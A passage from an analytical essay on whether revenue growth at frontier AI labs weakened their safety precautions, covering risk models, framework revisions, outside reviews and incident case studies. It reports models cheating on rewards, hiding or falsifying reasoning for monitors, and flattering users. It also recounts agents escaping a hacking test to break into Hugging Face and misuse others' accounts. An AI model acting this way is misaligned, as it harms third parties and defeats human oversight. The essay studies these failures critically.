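where *h* is the danger of having a model of the current capability in use, *v* is the speed at which capability is growing, and *k* is the danger that comes with each step up in capability. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces every later danger by the same proportion. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* works out, a danger of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which is a probability of about 11%.

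Safety knowledge, *S*, grows each month by 0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)), where *s* is the safety share. The first ½ represents learning that needs no reserved computing power, such as studying models already in use. The square-root term has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. After 18 months with a 5% share, *S* is 1.55 and the danger is 21% of what it would be with no safety knowledge. With a 14.8% share, *S* is 2.11 and the danger is 12% of that level. Nearly tripling the share therefore cuts the danger remaining after 18 months by a bit over two fifths.

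The figure of 14.8% comes from a limit on what customers can lose. In Gan's model, a regulator can take away at most 11.5% of the value customers would have received during the period, or about two months' worth. The regulator can therefore cut customers' share of computing power from 45% to 35.2% and give the difference to safety. Customers lose more than a fifth of their computing power but only 11.5% of the value, because Gan assumes that the last chips they get are worth the least to them. If the regulator also does more of the safety work early, the probability of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 51%.

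Why customers, when capability research creates the danger? Gan finds that a chip taken from capability research actually removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers. Slower progress gives safety knowledge time to build up before the most capable models arrive, and this outweighs the extra months of exposure along the way. But slower progress also delays the day when the research is finished and its chips become available for other uses. If customers can use those chips immediately, the delay is expensive. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, the delay costs little. The table gives the danger that each source removes per unit of lost customer value:

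| Where the extra safety computing comes from | Customers can use all the freed chips | Customers can use none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

A lab loses the same amount by taking computing power from either source if customers end up with 63.5% of it after the research is finished. Above that share, the lab loses less by taking it from customers, and below it, capability research should give up some too. Anthropic's prospectus, which Gan quotes, gives mixed evidence on whether chips can switch easily from research to customers. It describes the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests they can, but it also warns that Anthropic may be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change.

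The best source of chips for safety also depends on the size of the programme. The more chips customers lose, the more each further one is worth to them, so a regulator who wanted a much larger safety effort would have to take chips from capability research. At three times the baseline limit on customers' losses, taking chips from capability research sacrifices less value than taking them from customers, whatever happens to the freed chips.

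Gan thinks it may already be the cheaper source at Anthropic. It becomes cheaper when capability research takes more than 64% of computing power, and according to the company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to something other than serving paying customers.

That conclusion is uncertain, because Gan's list of inputs puts paying customers' share at 27–38% at most. At 38%, as little as 62% may be left for everything else, including safety research.

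The fall from 75% to 51% depends on several assumptions that nobody can check yet. The 75% is a judgement taken from an AI Futures Project example, and if the starting figure is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. Gan assumes that safety research is quite productive, setting its strength so that a 12-month pause at the beginning would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If it were only a tenth as productive, slowing capability research to free up chips for it would reduce the risk less than taking the chips from customers. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the period does and that safety knowledge never goes out of date, which would be false if a method worked on one model but failed on its successor.

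Gan's baseline model also assumes that the speed of learning depends on the share of computing power that safety gets, however large the total. A lab that doubled its computing power and halved its safety share would learn more slowly, even though its safety researchers had as many chips as before. Anyone who thinks the amount matters more, as defenders of the labs' growth tend to, should therefore reject this assumption before considering the model's results.

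The advice to start early holds up better. Anthropic has argued that some safety research is possible only on very capable models, which would be a reason to wait. In Gan's model, this could justify giving safety a rising share relative to customers only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the 18 months. A regulator also loses little by fixing the safety share before knowing how well the research works, unless that research also speeds up capabilities.

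Comparing Gan's figures with Anthropic's 6% requires converting them from shares of all computing power to shares of the computing power used for research. The 5% at full speed becomes about 9%, and the 14.8% becomes about 23%. Anthropic's July figure is below even the 9%. Including the work that Anthropic left out would narrow the gap and might close it, but the company hasn't said how large that work is.

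Gan's model also makes rivalry a weaker excuse for a low safety share. If a lab takes the extra computing power for safety from serving customers, it reaches every new capability on the same date as before, so it could nearly triple its safety share without falling behind in research. It would lose some sales, and a competitor that gained them might spend the revenue on more chips. The model omits this risk because it has only one lab, which obeys the regulator and has no profits to protect. A lab with Anthropic's cash reserves could bear the lost sales for some time, but giving up customers would be much harder for OpenAI, which is losing money.

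## Whether precautions weakened as revenue grew

No lab has published its safety spending for several consecutive years, but outsiders can track how the labs test their models, what they promise and what they disclose, all of which changed while revenue was growing fast. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or 15-fold over the two years. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so if growth weakens precautions, the effect should be largest at Anthropic.

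| Year | Growth in revenue | Weaker precautions | Stronger precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No comparable figure | | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind; OpenAI sets up a team on catastrophic risks |
| 2024 | 3.2× | OpenAI closes two safety teams | OpenAI and Google promise to publish safety tests |
| 2025 | 4.7× | OpenAI reportedly cuts testing from months to days; OpenAI and Google each release a model without a safety report | OpenAI and Anthropic give outside evaluators more information |
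| 2026 | 8× (annual rate, part of the year) | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Four labs take part in an outside assessment of their internal AI agents; Anthropic publishes long risk reports and delays its next model |

### Less testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that it wasn't very fair to describe the testing as reduced.

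A shorter testing period could be just as good if software does more of the work, but testers would have to work much faster. Suppose they take 30 days on average to find a particular dangerous ability, and are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking. They have a 95% chance of finding it within 90 days and a 21% chance within a week. If better tools make them five times as fast, their chance within a week rises to 69%. They would have to work about 13 times as fast to have the same chance in a week as they had in 90 days. Familiar tests might speed up that much. Working out what odd behaviour means is harder to speed up, so a short deadline probably harms foresight more than it harms routine checking.

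OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that month without a system card, the document in which a lab describes a model's safety tests. It said GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. But OpenAI had released an earlier product, Deep Research, weeks before publishing its safety report, and that report did call Deep Research a frontier model. OpenAI then revised its safety framework and dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had extra training in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Such tests show what a model could do if someone deliberately trained it for harm. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was glad overall that OpenAI updated the framework, but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

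The leadership of OpenAI's safety teams also kept changing. Two months after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in 2024, it moved the head of its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, to work on AI reasoning. In October, it disbanded its team on readiness for human-level AI when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. By April 2025, the new head of Preparedness had also left the job, and OpenAI had spread the work among several teams under one committee. All of the work may have continued, but when it is spread out like this, no manager's budget depends on looking for catastrophes.

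At the time, OpenAI's revenue was growing, but it was losing money and racing competitors, so any of the three views could explain these changes. Google's behaviour that spring helps a little to distinguish between them. Weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the best model available, Google still hadn't published a safety report. Google had enormous profits and OpenAI had none, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain both companies' behaviour. Competition could explain both, but so could commercial success, since both companies were selling more AI than a year earlier.

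Resignations are harder to interpret. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. After earlier departures, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) argued that people who fear AI wouldn't give up such a good place to make it safer unless the company had abandoned the effort. This argument is less convincing when a rival lab is hiring safety researchers. John Schulman, who led OpenAI's alignment work, went to Anthropic in August 2024, and a move like his can weaken one lab's safety work without reducing the total across labs.

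### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the precautions each level would require, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before they reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise.

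Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It also gave a reason for not pausing alone, writing that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes this passage along with the company's admission that the industry hadn't reached the consensus on risks the company had hoped for. According to Semafor, an executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

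These reasons are about rivalry, but they depend on an assumption about how dangerous the rivals are. In the earlier hypothetical race between two labs, a lab that takes the precaution when its rival doesn't lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points and its own chance of winning from 50% to 40%. Its caution still makes the world safer unless a win for the rival is more than 20 percentage points more likely to lead to a further catastrophe than a win of its own. At a gap of exactly 20 points, raising the rival's chance of winning by 10 percentage points adds as much risk as the precaution removes (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). The gap may be wider than that, but a successful company could easily overestimate how much safer the world is with itself in front, so a decision that its managers explain by rivalry may also stem partly from confidence.

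Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the promise to stop with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provision for outside review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Explaining itself in these ways costs Anthropic less than stopping would, and doesn't bind the company when stopping would be most expensive. But the old promise was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't accept similar limits. Even without the promise, the company delayed its next model in November.

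Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has become easier to change. The changelog in its July version lists four versions in the 29 months before February 2026 and five in the 19 weeks that followed. Some of those revisions may have been improvements, since a company learning about a new danger should update its rules. But a limit restrains a company less if the company can change it within weeks. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company had changed two of its thresholds since the previous report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

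The February revision roughly fits the crowding-out view's prediction that labs will loosen precautions in quiet periods without new evidence of safety. Anthropic had suffered no catastrophe, its revenue was rising fast, and six months later it raised its estimates of some risks. The company's explanation doesn't fit, because it said that rivals would carry on, not that its models had turned out to be less dangerous than it feared.

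### What outside evaluators could see

While the labs were weakening some promises, they were letting outsiders see more. Much of the evidence for this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5 before release, for which OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. A couple of months later, Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts of its assessment of whether Claude might sabotage people's work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents they use internally.

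These evaluators have sometimes reached unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusions about automated AI research. The report relied on a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Anthropic gave METR much more data that autumn, which suggests it wasn't only seeking praise.

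The lab still sets the terms of the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and they didn't change their conclusions. But they relied entirely on the company's internal report, so they could check its reasoning better than its facts.

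Anthropic's published risk reports are now also an important source. The August report is 186 pages long. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was sceptical of these reports at first but found that the company was disclosing alarming information it could have kept to itself. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out two changes for the worse. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after finding a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months.

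That gap is some evidence against the idea that a rich lab will at least do its routine checks well. Screening for dangerous requests is an established procedure, and Anthropic had the money and staff to maintain it. But the disclosure may reflect honesty as much as danger, as may the incidents reported by the largest airlines in Rose's study. Longer system cards and reports could likewise mean that a lab is testing more, or only that its models are stronger and it has more dangers to report.

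### How fast AI was speeding up research

The most disputed part of the August report was about AI's effect on Anthropic's own research. The policy sets a threshold for what it calls dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises in two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
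2. The automation of AI research is a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

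In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It therefore thought the public report had understated the acceleration, mainly by leaving out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was.

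METR's fuller investigation suggests that an exact figure would have been hard to give. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times wouldn't have surprised them. Given that range, nobody could say with confidence whether the speedup was above or below 2. An early-warning threshold should make a company more careful when it can't tell, but Anthropic gave readers the more comfortable answer, saying in its November prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the investigation, thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models.

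METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows the limits on outside scrutiny. Anthropic shared internal measurements and let METR interview staff, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a tradeoff, though he wanted fewer. If Anthropic's explanation is true, competition is limiting what the public can learn even from a company that wants to be open.

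Faster research also requires more precaution. A team that designs one new test for danger every three months used to produce four for each year of progress. If progress is now twice as fast, the same team produces two for the same amount of progress, and a six-month risk report like August's has to cover about as much change as a yearly report would have before.

### Employees who doubt their own models

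Some people who work with the strongest models think precautions have already fallen behind. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

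Her sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. The second is that researchers have relied on models to write out their reasoning so that monitors can check it, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors.

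Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models, so one proposed solution, using the best models only inside the labs, would protect customers but could still leave others at risk.

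Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but we can't tell from them what share of employees hold these views, or whether that share has grown. They would make up 1% of a workforce of 2,400, and not all of them worked at the companies. People who are alarmed also have more reason to talk to a journalist than people who aren't. A fear that executives will put profits first doesn't show that they have done so, and when Mills wrote, the companies hadn't released the models that worried people most.

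The story is better evidence about dissent. If success had made everyone at these labs agree that the danger was under control, she would have had trouble finding so many people who thought otherwise. Dissent has evidently survived years of extraordinary growth, but it may not affect decisions. As at Nokia, warnings may not reach the top, and some AI researchers may be talking to reporters because talking to their managers didn't work. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* described a warning from a senior researcher after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. The researcher felt able to give this warning publicly while still employed there.

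### Whether the richest companies are the safest

If safety depended only on profits, Google and Meta should be ahead of everyone else, because their parent businesses earn far more than Anthropic or OpenAI. The best-known safety comparison is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. It grades companies on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The table combines the overall scores in *AI Safety Index* (2025) with results from the latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July.

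| Lab | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 | Governance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | C+ | D | C− |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F | D+ |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | D− | F | F |

Google DeepMind came third and Meta fourth, behind two companies that depend on investors, so money clearly isn't enough to earn a high score. The ranking also doesn't support the simplest version of the crowding-out view, in which faster revenue growth means weaker precautions, because Anthropic had the fastest-growing revenue and the highest score. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, so it may have ranked first regardless of its revenue.

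This is why Rose's comparison of each airline with itself was so useful, and the index allows a crude version of it. In the year to July 2026, Anthropic's score barely moved, while OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta gained between 0.18 and 0.26 points. Only xAI showed any sign of its score falling as sales rose. Compared with the previous edition, from winter 2025, OpenAI dropped from C+ to C. The institute has also changed its indicators between editions, so a difference of a fifth of a point could come from those changes rather than from the labs.

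Two of the index's six categories, risk assessment and existential safety, come closest to measuring foresight. The labs differ much less in how well they prepare for catastrophe than in how they run and explain themselves. When the 2026 category grades are converted back into points, those two categories account for only about a twelfth of Anthropic's total lead over DeepMind, though rounding to letters could hide some of the difference. The rest comes from governance, safety frameworks, information sharing and present harms. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) identifies as the industry's weakest category.

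Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades using 37 indicators. According to Axios, they relied mainly on public policies, research and company disclosures, along with a survey that five of the nine companies completed. xAI was among those that didn't reply. Ten of the indicators are about sharing information, so a lab will score badly if it keeps good work private and may score too well if it writes well about modest work. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, finds it hard to reconcile Anthropic's first place with the reviewers' own criticism of its "questionable military engagements". This objection shows how much a single grade can conceal, though it isn't about foresight.

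### Why the trend can't identify the cause

Even a clear decline in precautions wouldn't show that success had caused it, because too many other things changed at the same time. Suppose a lab's level of precaution, *P*, depends on its revenue, *R*, and on how strong its rivals are, *C*:

*P* = 10 + *b* × *R* + *c* × *C*

Here *b* and *c* are the effects that a researcher wants to estimate. If *R* and *C* both rise by 1 every year, and *P* falls by 1 every year, the data show only that *b* + *c* = −1. All of these explanations then fit perfectly:

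| Explanation | Effect of revenue, *b* | Effect of rivalry, *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Success crowds out precaution | −1 | 0 |
| Rivalry squeezes it | 0 | −1 |
| Profits pay for it, but rivalry takes away more | +2 | −3 |

Revenue and rivalry have mostly risen together at the frontier labs. Another ten years of that pattern wouldn't help a researcher separate their effects on precautions, because that requires years in which the two move differently.

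Model capability also makes it hard to tell how revenue affects precautions, because a stronger model brings in more revenue and gives the lab more dangers to test for and write about. A researcher who found that safety reports grew longer as revenue rose might conclude that the revenue had paid for more caution, when stronger models had caused both increases.

Regulation has grown too. GovAI notes that the labs' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Once the law requires a company to have a safety framework, having one is weak evidence of what its managers would have chosen on their own. Commercial success may even have helped bring about these laws by making AI important enough for legislators to care about.

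Overconfidence could also have come before success. Trout includes the "winner's curse" among the problems of young industries full of start-ups. When several people bid for something of uncertain value, the winner tends to be the one who overestimated it most. In AI, the founders who raised the most money and took the largest risks may have been the most optimistic from the start. Their companies would then be successful and overconfident, but success would not have caused the overconfidence.

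Researchers also have very few labs to compare. If they ranked five labs by success and again by safety, the two rankings would match exactly, or be exact opposites, one time in 60 by chance. If they allowed one pair of neighbours to be out of order, the chance would rise to one in 12, above the one in 20 that researchers usually accept. The five labs are also not fully independent cases, because they hire one another's staff, are subject to many of the same laws and change their policies in response to one another.

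## Whether labs spend before a failure or after it

Another test of foresight is whether labs invest in precautions before the failures they are meant to prevent. Cyert and March's theory of aspiration levels predicts that labs will search for solutions mostly after something has gone wrong. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two failures: a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 by models that OpenAI was testing. In both cases, people at OpenAI saw early signs of trouble but carried on, and most of the new precautions came after the failure. But OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, a powerful new model, before it had harmed anyone, because of a framework OpenAI first published in 2023.

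### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

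The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward during training. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. Some experienced staff who spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions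 alone. It launched the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Invented figures can illustrate how strong the testers' unease was as evidence. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault that no automated test measures, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 24% chance of a serious fault. If the fault is flattery, users will probably like the update at least as much as a sound one, so a good A/B result shouldn't lower the 24%, however many users are in the test.

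OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for a while, and its researchers were studying whether people come to rely on ChatGPT emotionally. But nobody had turned this work into a test that an update had to pass. March's theory predicts that a company will follow quick, numerical feedback like the user ratings over slow, vague warnings like these. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post that reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, quotes the company as admitting that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

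Afterwards OpenAI added flattery to its launch tests and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality, even when users liked the model and the only evidence was testers' judgement. Previously it had used its tests for deception and made-up answers more to track progress than to stop a launch.

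This was mainly a failure of product safety. Quick feedback misled OpenAI before the launch, but it also helped the company correct the mistake within days. The case helps show how a company treats a warning it can't measure, but it is weak evidence that success caused the failure, because a struggling company would have had just as much reason to trust favourable ratings.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

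In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack computers. It had switched off their usual safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. Agents running on these models left the test environment, broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers, and used other people's accounts at four more services. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its products, also took part.

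The dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident show how many chances it had to intervene:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it wasn't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had compromised an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.
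- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity, and the next day it connected this to Hugging Face.

By then Hugging Face had itself stopped the intrusion and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. The victim therefore noticed the attack before the company whose models carried it out.

OpenAI's monitoring produced at least two alerts, and people investigated both, but no rule made them stop when they didn't understand what they were seeing. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for such incidents didn't grasp the significance of the agents' behaviour in early July, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses can make people more willing to take risks. The compromise of 5 July was a near miss of this kind, and staff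 repaired what had broken and resumed two days later.

The lesson of 2025 could have helped here, but OpenAI had promised to take unquantified doubts seriously only when deciding whether to launch a model. The breach happened during an internal test, and the main model involved was never going to be launched, so the promise didn't apply. This fits the prediction that a company will mostly work on preventing a repeat of its last failure.

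A smaller episode from the same month followed a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed the breach, describes a model built to work on long tasks. In a small internal trial, staff ran into new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and only then used the failures to design new tests, though keeping the trial small was a form of foresight.

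### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July, it said it was already imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI announced both steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the halt.

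The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI hasn't said when the hold began. Even if it began on 20 July, when the company traced the breach to its own models, it lasted less than six weeks. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. The further delay later in September, after another model reached the internet, suggests either that the new safeguards weren't strong enough or that OpenAI had become quicker to stop.

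The main lasting changes were these:

| | Before the breach | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Some internal uses and training runs | All reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools |
| Response to the most serious alerts | On-call staff judged whether to stop the work | Staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
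| Isolation from the internet | Varied by task, with some services shared | Independent layers of controls for risky work |

OpenAI's descriptions of its old monitoring don't quite agree. On 18 August the company wrote that the monitoring had focused on internal use of its best models and on their reinforcement learning runs. Its technical report says the focus was on internal coding rather than research work, which implies less protection where the breach began. METR's October review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), found gaps in the monitoring as it stood in July. OpenAI has since widened the coverage.

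OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, though the amount varies a great deal between tasks. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring. The figure doesn't show what share of OpenAI's computing power goes to safety, because it isn't 20% of everything the company runs internally (Heath, 2026, *Will Anthropic slow down?*). If a lab uses 100 units of computing power, 25 of them on work it monitors this way, the monitoring adds 5 units.

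Monitoring is also only partly foresight, because it can catch behaviour that nobody predicted, but only once a model has tried it. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but showing that a system would have caught a known attack is easier than showing that it will catch the next one. The alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June staff received an alert and let the test continue. The rule about pausing within 30 minutes may therefore matter more than the extra computing power.

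### The threshold that OpenAI wrote in advance

The case of Astra began differently. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that this unreleased model had "Critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to meet that threshold:

1. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
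2. It can devise and carry out a complete new kind of cyberattack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

The threshold is part of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023. No OpenAI model had reached it before. Although Astra had played no part in the breach, OpenAI suspended internal work with it that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model in which it could act as an agent. The framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

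This is good evidence of foresight. In 2023 someone at OpenAI wrote down what the company should do about a danger that no model yet posed, and the company did it. OpenAI also acted when it only knew that it couldn't rule out the danger. Anthropic was less cautious that same month about its own threshold for AI that speeds up research. By 1 September, further testing had convinced OpenAI that Astra did meet OpenAI's threshold.

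But the framework had not prepared OpenAI for the breach. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below Critical, and Sol still helped break into Hugging Face. A threshold for hacking ability doesn't show whether a model will hack something it shouldn't. OpenAI now says it needs an approach that goes beyond the framework.

The timing also makes it hard to know how OpenAI would have treated Astra had it not just had a breach. The results came 17 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, when security staff were already rebuilding their controls and the public was watching. The threshold also didn't delay Astra for long. OpenAI released the model in early September, about four weeks after the first warning, and reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

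One of the tests that Astra passed was based on the breach. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of completing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests simulating the original conditions, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a failure that OpenAI already knew about, but it is weaker evidence about failures that don't resemble the breach.

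### Whether the delay shows neglect

Spending after a failure can be reasonable, because a failure provides information. Suppose monitoring costs $20 million a month and would prevent a type of incident that costs the company $500 million. The monitoring is worth buying if the chance of an incident is above 4% a month. A manager who puts the chance at 1% will turn it down, and may sensibly accept it after an incident raises the estimate to 10%. The manager is as careful as before but has more information. This defence is weaker for OpenAI than for most companies, because OpenAI had much of the information before the breach. The events of 27 June and 5 July should already have raised its estimate.

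People who believe that profits pay for safety can cite OpenAI's two-week halt, but the company was still making heavy losses, so investors rather than profits made the halt affordable. Its commercial success did make stopping easier. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year by September, and its existing products kept selling during the halt. A start-up whose survival depended on its next model would have found it much harder to stop for two weeks.

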